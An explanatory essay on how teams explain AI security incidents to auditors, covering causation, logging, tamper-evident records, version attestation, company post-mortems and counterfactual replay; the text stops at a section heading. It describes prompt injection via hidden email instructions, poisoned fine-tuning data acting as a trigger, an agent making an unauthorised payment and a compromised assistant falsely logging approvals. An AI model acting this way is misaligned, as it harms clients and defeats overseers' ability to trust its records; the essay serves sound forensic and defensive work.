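# Explaining AI security incidents to auditors: what can be shown about why a model acted as it did

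## What has to be explained after an AI security incident

An AI security incident is an event in which an attack on an AI system, or an action by the system itself, harms or exposes data, money, other systems or people. Typical cases are a chatbot leaking customer records and an automated assistant making a payment nobody approved. The team that ran the system then has to explain the incident to an auditor, which here means anyone outside the team who must judge its explanation, whether internal audit, an external assessor or a regulator. After an ordinary computer break-in, investigators can usually point to the flaw the intruder used and the files the intruder took. With a language model, the software may have run as its makers intended while the harm came from text the model generated, and the hard part is explaining why it generated that text.

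*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case, the advisory example. A regulated financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant is an agent, meaning that software lets the model take actions as well as produce text. It can look up documents, read a customer's past conversations and execute transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and then it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

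The investigation starts with at least six possible causes. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, the extra training examples that adapt a general model to a particular job. Someone may have corrupted a document that the assistant looks up. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in text that the assistant reads (prompt injection). The provider may have updated the model. The layer that authorises the assistant's transactions may be too weak. Or there may have been no attack, and a properly working model produced a harmful output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat this last possibility as the null hypothesis, which is useful because security teams tend to look for an intruder. The steering and the transaction are separate harms and may have different causes.

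### Where a cause can sit

A deployed assistant has several parts, and different people can change each of them. One part is the model's weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn input text into output. Poisoned fine-tuning data corrupts the weights, and a model update replaces them. Even the developer may not foresee the effect of a change. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that OpenAI had only a hypothesis about the cause, which was that several training changes may have combined badly even though each had looked beneficial alone.

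The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. Anyone who can edit it can change the assistant's behaviour without changing the model's weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt by someone who had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

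The model also receives text from the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches for material relevant to each request. The system prompt, the user's messages, the retrieved documents and the results of any actions make up the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. A corrupted document or an injected instruction affects the response through the context, without changing the model.

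Tools are programs the model can call, such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Permissions determine what those programs will do at the model's request. In the advisory example, the steering requires only words, but the transaction requires a tool that can move money and a permission that allows it.

The last part is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one at random, usually from the likelier ones. Two runs on an identical context can therefore differ even when nothing is broken. The sampling step can also break. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 misconfiguration that occasionally gave high probabilities to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. A separate fault in the same period meant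 that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Changes outside a model's weights can look to users like the model misbehaving. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour, and a new line in the system prompt called for short answers. The changes reached different users on different dates, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

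### Four questions, and what explanation methods can answer

An auditor has to find out what happened, what caused it, who controlled that cause, and whether the fix removes it. Baggili and Behzadan (2019) asked similar questions in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, where they proposed making the investigation of AI failures a branch of digital forensics. For each failure, they asked what sequence of events led to it, whether anyone acted maliciously, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, focused on whether the AI system caused the incident and why.

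Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) paired each question an investigator might ask with the evidence that could bear on it, and judged whether existing forensic techniques were adequate. They found that existing techniques can establish what actions an AI system performed, but that linking those actions to a user's input requires new techniques, even though investigators can obtain the evidence by ordinary means. Investigators need that link to attribute a malicious action to a person.

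Who had control is a separate question from what caused the incident. In the Grok case, a change to the prompt caused the incident, but the company also had to explain how an employee could make that change without review. In the advisory example, an outsider might have written the corrupted document, the firm might have stored it, and the provider might have supplied the software that relied on it.

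The fix also needs its own evidence, because deleting a corrupted document does not repair poisoned weights. A problem can also stop without anyone learning its cause, particularly if a team reverses every recent change at once. During its 2025 faults, Anthropic reversed one change on its Sonnet 4 model as a precaution, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the bug there. The precaution was sensible, but it would not support telling an auditor that the bug had affected Sonnet 4.

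Researchers built most explanation methods for narrower purposes than explaining a security incident. Input attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. If it picks out a sentence in a retrieved document, the auditor still doesn't know who wrote the sentence, whether the assistant would have behaved differently without it, or whether deleting it is enough to fix the problem. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but it doesn't identify who supplied the examples either. Staeves and colleagues add that nobody has yet evaluated explanation methods for their forensic value, that most of them require input data an investigator may not have, and that their results have an unknown margin of error.

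They advise starting with ordinary documents such as policies, audit results and version histories, and examining the model last. They tested their catalogue of evidence on the US investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car struck a pedestrian. Of the thirty relevant items in the public file, 26 belonged to governance and quality assurance. This is a good reason to start with documents when the question is who controlled what. It is less helpful in a case like the advisory example, where every document could be in order and the assistant could still be recommending a fraud.

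### What counts as a cause

The usual legal test of causation is counterfactual: whether, "but for the defendant's action", the victim would have been harmed as she was (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation in the Law*). For an AI system, a but-for cause is a factor without which the behaviour would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. The definition includes "much less likely" because sampling can make a model's behaviour vary between runs. Suppose the assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 90 runs out of 100 with a certain document in its context, and in 5 out of 100 without it. The document is a but-for cause, even though the assistant sometimes recommends the product without it.

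The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. If the poisoned weights and the corrupted document could each produce the steering alone, removing either one changes nothing, and an investigator who removes only one at a time will wrongly rule out both. Courts depart from the test in such cases and hold both wrongdoers liable. An investigator has to remove the possible causes together as well as separately.

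The test can also count too many things as causes, since the fraud would not have happened but for the firm's decision to buy an assistant. Lawyers deal with this through a second requirement, "proximate cause", which excludes connections that are too remote or unusual. It has no precise definition, and scholars dispute whether it is a matter of fact or policy.

Accident investigators use a looser notion, the contributing factor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) defines this as a factor whose absence would probably have prevented the accident, made its consequences less serious, or prevented another contributing factor. The ATSB uses "probably" to mean a likelihood of more than 66 per cent, while the threshold in Australian civil proceedings is more than 50 per cent. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Causal Factor* entry is narrower and covers only things whose removal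 would in all likelihood have prevented the event itself.

The Australian definition is applied to each link in a causal chain separately. If careless review of the fine-tuning data let the poisoned examples in, and those examples produced the steering, then the careless review is also a contributing factor. But certainty about the whole chain falls as the chain grows. If there are three independent links, each 70 per cent certain, there is only about a one-in-three chance that fixing the first would have prevented the accident. The ATSB accepts this uncertainty because its purpose is to find things worth repairing, and it leaves blame to others. An auditor who has to assign responsibility can't do so from a list of contributing factors alone.

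Most AI security incidents will have several such factors. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a prompt injection that makes an agent send private data to a stranger. One factor is a web page containing the malicious text, and another is software that failed to screen what the agent read. Different people can act on each. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD's proposed form for reporting incidents asks about both direct causes and contributing factors.

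### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose someone asks the assistant why it recommended the fraudulent product, and it replies that the product suited the client's appetite for risk. If the recommendation in fact came from poisoned training examples, the answer sounds convincing but is wrong about the cause. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge bases a legal decision on it.

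Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its output.

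Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, and they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Researchers have not settled on such measures. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still rely on indirect tests that are based on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. A security team that presents an explanation should therefore be able to name the test used to assess its faithfulness.

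### Who can see what

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on what they can examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access means having the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access means having the logs and settings of its deployment, including prompts, the retrieval store and records of tool use. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. In practice, an investigator may have only part of a level, such as the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt. In the advisory example, a different party has each level of access.

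| Party | Access | Evidence within reach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | White-box | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering (high confidence) |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | Logs, prompts, retrieval store, records of tools and policy checks | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
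| Regulator | Black-box | Outputs, plus whatever the others hand over | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source is unclear (low confidence) |

The confidence levels are part of the invented story and deserve some suspicion. The provider's finding rests on training-data attribution, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as approximate in large models and as an indicator rather than proof. The firm's first finding shows that the document was not sufficient by itself, but the poisoned weights might still have needed it as a trigger. The firm's second finding does not rule out a fault in the authorisation layer, because a badly written rule that runs as configured will still approve a bad transaction.

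The regulator is worst placed to explain the incident. By the time it investigates, the provider has updated the original model, and the regulator can test only a surrogate, a model that imitates the assistant's behaviour, so it cannot tell whether the fault was in the assistant's model or in what that model read.

As a result, the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to reach, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun call an inversion. The provider holds the weights and training data, which last for years. The context and tool activity occur close to the harm but vanish quickly unless someone arranged to record them. The incentives are awkward too, since in the advisory example the company best able to show that the model was at fault is the one that supplied it.

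The provider may also lack some of what it needs. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to users' conversations, which kept them from examining the exchanges that would have helped them reproduce the bugs. A firm may therefore have the conversation in which the harm occurred but not the model that produced it, and the provider that has the model may never have seen the conversation.

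## Logs, configuration records and change histories

Investigators of an AI failure usually start with the records the software made at the time. A trace records an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls in time order. A configuration record shows which model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and settings were in use on a given date. A change history shows who altered them and when.

### What a record of one action should contain

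Suppose the auditor in the advisory example asks only about the unauthorised transaction. The firm would need a record of it containing the following items, each of which helps to test a different explanation.

| Item | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|
| The full context, exactly as the model received it | Prompt injection. If the context holds no hidden instruction, suspicion moves towards the weights |
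| Model version | A model update, or poisoned fine-tuning data if the trouble began with a newly fine-tuned version |
| System prompt version | An edit to the standing instructions |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how readily the software picks less likely words) and the random seed | An unlucky draw from a properly working model, or a fault in the sampling step |
| Retrieved documents, each with its hash | A corrupted document in the retrieval store |
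| Tool calls and their results | An instruction that arrived inside a tool's result, or a fault in the tool itself |
| Permission checks, with the rule applied and its version | A weak authorisation layer |
| Timestamps | Any suspected cause that turns out to have come after the behaviour |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. Changing one character of a document changes its hash, so an investigator can compare the logged hash with the hash of the approved copy and see whether the assistant read an altered version. The investigator cannot recover the text from the hash, so someone also has to keep the documents.

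*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a recorder that saves eight fields for each action. One field holds the action the model proposed and another holds the command that actually ran. If the model proposed a payment of £500 and the payment system received an order for £5,000, the fault lies in the software between them. Other fields hold the verdict of each policy check, the prompt that a human approver saw, and the hashes of the retrieved sources. Separate fields also make a long log much easier to search. In tests on synthetic agent activity, every result of a structured query for policy decisions was relevant, compared with about one in 77 results of a plain text search.

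By design, the recorder omits the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this text varies between providers and versions, raises privacy concerns, and may be covered by contract terms that forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it because it may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. It seems better to have the text when explaining an incident, provided nobody treats it as proof of why the model acted.

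It also matters who writes each record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a constructed case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery. But the server that issues permissions has no approval covering that email, so the claim is false. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen the confirmation and might not have checked further.

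That finding depends on the permission server's log being complete. In the same case, a storage migration destroys an hour of that log, so Zhao's verdict on an email sent in that hour is "undecidable". Even complete records would not show what the person who clicked the confirmation had understood.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers from most to least volatile:

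1. Memory on the chips that run the model, which holds its intermediate calculations. The next request may overwrite it, and recovery usually requires special instruments installed beforehand.
2. The assembled context.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which an investigator can have only if someone was capturing them.
4. The working memory of the server and the agent software.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing decisions.
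6. The retrieval store, which changes as people add, remove or re-index documents.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and the agent's own long-term memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer made the model.

This order is a proposal that nobody has tried on a large set of real investigations. It also depends partly on the deployment. For example, a firm that deletes its agent's traces every week but archives its retrieval store would want to collect the traces first.

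The second layer matters most for a firm like the one in the advisory example. The assistant's software assembles the context afresh for each message and normally discards it after the model has answered. The parts of that context may survive in different places, but the document store has changed since, so the same search may now return different documents. An investigator who reassembles the context a month later therefore has only an estimate of what the model received.

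The 2026 Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning shows how a reconstructed context can be wrong. In the affected sessions, Anthropic's software sent each request with an instruction to discard all but the latest block of reasoning. Someone who rebuilt the context from the saved conversation would have included the discarded reasoning. A useful log therefore records the context after the last piece of software has altered it.

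Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If the steering in the advisory example went on for several weeks before anyone complained, a 30-day limit could have deleted the earliest cases, which would show when it started. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where an agent helps people make financial decisions or can make purchases, even before anyone has reported an incident.

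### Logs that reveal tampering

A firm under investigation has a motive to edit its logs, and so does an attacker who has broken into them. The usual protection is a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, each row of the log contains a number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the software computes as

hash of row *n* = H(hash of row *n* − 1, *n*, contents of row *n*)

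where H is a standard hash function. If someone edits row 40, its contents no longer match its hash. If they also recompute that hash, row 41 no longer matches. An auditor can recompute the chain from the beginning and find the first break. Write-once storage adds a second protection, because it refuses to change or delete anything already written.

If a log is protected only by a hash chain, someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it from row 40 onwards and recompute every later hash. They can also cut off the end, since the first 40 rows of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system whose log has this weakness, recommends depositing the latest hash and the number of entries with a second party. The financial firm could send both to its auditor every night. Any later rewrite of the rows covered by that deposit would then produce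 a hash that did not match the auditor's copy.

Tamper-evident logging adds little delay or expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of about 48 millionths of a second per event, and publishing the hashes on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests. Yet *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents.

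A hash chain shows that nobody has altered a record since a certain time, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it. If a compromised assistant logs "client approved" when no client did, the false entry still gets a valid hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an attacker controls the machine, their recorder can protect only the older entries. They also do not promise a complete log, since an event that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap in the chain.

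Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log, in both directions, with a record that the agent cannot write to. In the advisory example, that record would be the bank's payment ledger. A payment with no matching log entry means the assistant's log is incomplete, and a log entry with no matching payment means the action failed or never took place. The ledger doesn't show the steering, which leaves no trace outside the conversations unless clients kept copies.

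Privacy rules can also leave a log intact but nearly empty. After a set period, *aiAuthZ* makes the contents of old rows unrecoverable and keeps only their hashes and the decisions reached, so the chain still passes its checks. An investigator can prove that the system allowed a payment on a certain date but can no longer find out what the model had read.

### Which model produced the behaviour

The model version in a firm's log is normally whatever name the provider's service reported. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, note that a customer sends data and receives a claim about which model ran. They evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that customers needed the provider's help to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against that provider.

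Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability model version attestation, meaning a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. In the advisory example, the provider has already updated the model, so without attestation the regulator cannot tie the harm to a particular version.

Researchers have proposed partial substitutes. Zhou and colleagues define a faithful service as one whose outputs, for every input, follow nearly the same probability distribution as those of the model the customer contracted for. The definition compares distributions because sampling makes single answers vary, so one odd answer is weak evidence of which model gave it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests for this from outside the service by asking it everyday questions and comparing its answers with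 those of a reference copy that the tester trusts. The test needs at most a few hundred words or word fragments of output. But it checks the service only on the day it is run, so it can't provide evidence about an earlier date unless the firm also ran it then.

How much an outsider can test also depends on what the provider returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that in March 2025 OpenAI's interface could return probabilities for up to 20 candidate words or word fragments at each step, while Anthropic's returned none.

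*AEX* (2026) proposes that the provider's interface sign each request together with its response. The signature would settle any dispute about what the model answered, but it would not show which weights produced the answer unless the provider also signed a statement identifying them and the customer had some reason to believe it.

An accurate version name can still fail to show how a request was served. In August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming feature, and the answers got worse. A customer's log would have shown "Sonnet 4" for both good and bad answers. The definition of attestation therefore has to include the serving conditions as well as the weights.

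### What to put in an incident report

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups and ask what information would test each. System factors come from how people built the agent: its training data, feedback and methods, its system prompt, and its scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with excessive access, or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles its inputs. It may overlook something, misjudge its significance, choose badly between options, or carry out a sound choice incorrectly.

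The third group needs to be explained carefully to an auditor. Ezell and colleagues use it to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. A statement that the assistant "failed to notice" a warning about the fraudulent product describes the failure accurately but does not establish its cause.

They recommend that an incident report contain:

- activity logs, with personal and other sensitive details removed
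- the exact model and system version, with links to any public documentation
- settings such as temperature and random seed, so that others can reconstruct the incident
- each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, what information it opens up, and what access it requires

Developers and deployers should keep a fuller set of records and give it to investigators who ask. It should include the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, a change log for each new version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Tool states are easy to forget. In the advisory example, a client might have granted a standing payment permission months earlier, and the conversation that led to the transaction might not mention it.

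Ezell and colleagues applied the scheme to EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the missing filters as a system factor. They could not tell whether the model had wrongly treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or had identified it as suspect and complied anyway. Each would need a different fix. They say investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to get further.

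### What company post-mortems established

Several companies have published accounts of failures in their own models, and these show what good records can establish. The least detailed is xAI's account of Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025. The company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, dated the unauthorised change to the prompt to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. A time that exact suggests that xAI had a log of changes to the prompt. The statement gave no test result to confirm that the change caused the remarks, although the match between an instruction about a political topic and a sudden preoccupation with one is strong evidence in itself. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that xAI did not disclose who made the change. xAI promised to publish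 its prompts from then on and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, to stop employees from changing them without review.

xAI explained its next failure much better. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. the night before, which had added old instructions to the prompt. The change history gave xAI a possible cause, and it then ran experiments, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. The experiments identified three instructions: not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. xAI deleted the added instructions and,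 according to a repost of its full statement at *Groks instructies*, simulated the original posts and threads to check that the problem had gone. It published no figures from any of these tests.

Outsiders could not have found this cause in the public records. Two days after the incident, the independent researcher Simon Willison searched xAI's published prompts and guessed that a line permitting "politically incorrect" claims was to blame. xAI later identified different lines as the cause, and Willison found that they were missing from the published history. xAI was copying prompts to the public page by hand, and the page omitted lines that were in use. An auditor should ask whether a change history comes from the live system or from someone's summary of it.

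OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows that a company can know exactly what it changed in a model and still be unable to name the cause of the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The responses were more balanced after the restoration, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible.

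But the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the rollback removed all of them together. To find out which changes mattered in combination, OpenAI would have had to train further versions, each with one change left out. It reported no such runs in its post. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check.

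The three faults at Anthropic in August 2025 were harder to find, because they overlapped and none involved a new model. One fault, which misrouted requests, began on 5 August and affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but nobody immediately connected them with the change, because Anthropic had records of both but no way to match complaints to recent changes. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

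A second fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a problem in which the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. A change history that went back only a few weeks would not have included the December change.

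The evidence for this fault differed from model to model. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and wrote a short program that reproduced the underlying error. For Opus 3, Anthropic had only user complaints consistent with the fault, and it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's report graded the three findings separately, as a careful report would.

Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Code matches complaints to three changes, which went live on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Engineers had tested the last change, an instruction to write briefly, for weeks without seeing harm. During the investigation they ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. A bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning took more than a week to confirm, partly because an unrelated change to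 how that reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most of the sessions engineers checked. They needed a configuration record for their own test systems as much as for their customers' systems. Anthropic did not say what share of the complaints each change accounted for.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault with a more complete explanation. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI sorted its traffic by configuration and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. The personality's prompt asked for playful language and never mentioned goblins, so it explained only part of the habit. OpenAI then found in its training records that a reward meant to encourage the personality had tended to favor answers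 containing the creatures. Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause, had the habit even without the personality. A business using the model could have recorded every mention in its own logs, but those logs would not have shown the reward.

Records can establish the order of events, the versions in force and, if the logs are accurate and complete, who changed what. They do not show why a model's weights produced a particular action in a particular context. After Grok's July failure, the programmer Ian Bicking argued, in a comment that Willison quoted, that a small change of prompt could not push other models into Nazism. Even if xAI identified the right three lines, that does not explain why Grok responded to them as it did. In the advisory example, the firm's logs might show the right prompt, clean documents and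 an approved model version alongside a recommendation to buy the fraudulent product. The firm would then have good reason to suspect the weights, but it could not use the logs to investigate them.

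## Replaying the incident with one thing changed

The firm in the advisory example can go beyond its logs by running the assistant again. In a replay, an investigator gives the system the recorded context of the incident, either unchanged or with one factor altered, and counts how often the harm recurs. This applies the but-for test. It is the closest an investigation can get to a controlled experiment, and it requires no theory of how the model works inside.

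Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should have evidence from replaying the incident with that one thing changed. Someone who only reads the finished trace cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it.

### The procedure

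1. Restore the system to a chosen point before the harm, with the same model version, system prompt, settings, context and tool state.
2. Decide what will count as the harmful action, before looking at any results. A rule that a program can check, such as "the assistant calls the payment tool without an approval", is better than another model's opinion, which adds errors of its own.
3. Run the unchanged version many times and record how often the harm occurs.
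4. Change one factor and run the new version the same number of times.
5. Report the difference between the two rates, with an interval for how much of it chance could explain.

To measure a document's full effect, the investigator has to start the replay before the assistant first read it. Suppose the assistant read the suspect document before its second message and made the payment after its tenth. If the investigator deletes the document but replays only from the tenth message, the context still contains eight messages that the assistant wrote after reading it, so the document will look less important than it was.

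The investigator must also decide what to replace the document with. It could be the approved version, or a harmless text of the same length in case length alone makes a difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also suggest keeping the words and changing only their apparent source. They cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning.

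### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the firm and the provider together run four versions of the incident, 200 times each, with a dummy payment system. The base model is the provider's model before fine-tuning. All the figures are invented.

| Suspect document | Model | Runs with the harmful action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Fine-tuned | 62 of 200 | 31% |
| Removed | Fine-tuned | 4 of 200 | 2% |
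| Present | Base | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Removed | Base | 2 of 200 | 1% |

With the fine-tuned model, the document raises the rate from 2 to 31 per cent, an effect of 29 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.034

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent interval of about 22 to 36 points.

A firm that could run only the first two versions would blame the document. A provider that compared only the first and third would find an effect of 28 points and blame the fine-tuning. Each would have identified a real factor but missed how much its effect depends on the other. The document adds only 2 points with the base model, and fine-tuning adds only 1 point without the document. With 200 runs, neither difference is distinguishable from chance. If the two effects added up, the rate with both present would be about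 4 per cent, so the other 27 points depend on the combination.

The table doesn't show why the combination is so harmful. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data so that this particular document would act as a trigger, or fine-tuning may have made the model rely too readily on any document it retrieves. Replays with other misleading documents would help to distinguish between these explanations.

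An auditor may ask a narrower question. Given that the harm did occur with the document present, how likely is it that it would not have occurred without it? This is the probability of necessity. Out of every 100 runs with the document, 31 are harmful, and without it 2 are. Even if both of those 2 would have been harmful either way, the other 29 depended on the document, so the probability is at least

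(31 − 2) / 31 ≈ 94%

This minimum holds only if the replays match the conditions of the incident, the two versions differed only in the document, and the incident can be treated as one more run of the kind in the first row. The minimum is the exact figure if the document never prevents a harmful action that would otherwise have happened. Because the 2 per cent is based on four harmful runs, the minimum could be from roughly 83 to 98 per cent, allowing for chance.

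The same calculation for the fine-tuning gives about 90 per cent. The two figures add up to far more than 100 per cent because a harm that needs both factors counts fully towards each. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem with two steps in a single run. If a failure happens only when both steps go wrong, testing each while the other stays wrong makes each look wholly responsible. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility between them. An auditor should not read the document's 94 per cent as its share of the blame.

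Because the unchanged version is harmless in 69 per cent of runs, a team that edits the system prompt, reruns the incident once and gets a clean result has learned very little. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with real agents. When agents made up to three fresh attempts at failed web tasks with no guidance, they succeeded on 6.90 per cent of them. When they first reflected on their mistakes, they succeeded on only 4.29 per cent. In one of the unguided successes, the agents never found data on how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but they guessed 30 per cent from general knowledge and were right. The only way to tell whether a fix works is to run the unfixed version as many times as the fixed one.

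### Why the same input gives different outputs

Replaying the same request can produce different outputs, most obviously because of sampling, in which the software picks each next word partly at random. An investigator can often turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely next word, but the outputs still vary. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" while eight said "New York City".

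The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so with three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. This means the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Inside a model, that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, and so on how busy it is. Other customers' traffic can therefore shift a result very slightly. When two words are almost equally likely, that shift can change which one the software picks, and everything after that word may then be different.

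Thinking Machines rewrote the software to do its calculations in the same order however busy the server was, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A provider could accept that delay in an investigation. But the incident happened on the standard software, so the rewritten software may consistently give a different answer from the one the client received.

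Customers of a hosted model have less control over a replay. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they ran themselves, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the host may have ignored the seed.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list hidden routing between models and silent updates by the provider as two further sources of variation. These are worse for an investigator because more replays average out sampling and rounding but cannot recover the rate of a model the provider has replaced. An update halfway through the experiment can also look like an effect of the document. Running the versions in random order, instead of finishing one before starting the next, protects against that.

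### How well replays reproduce failures

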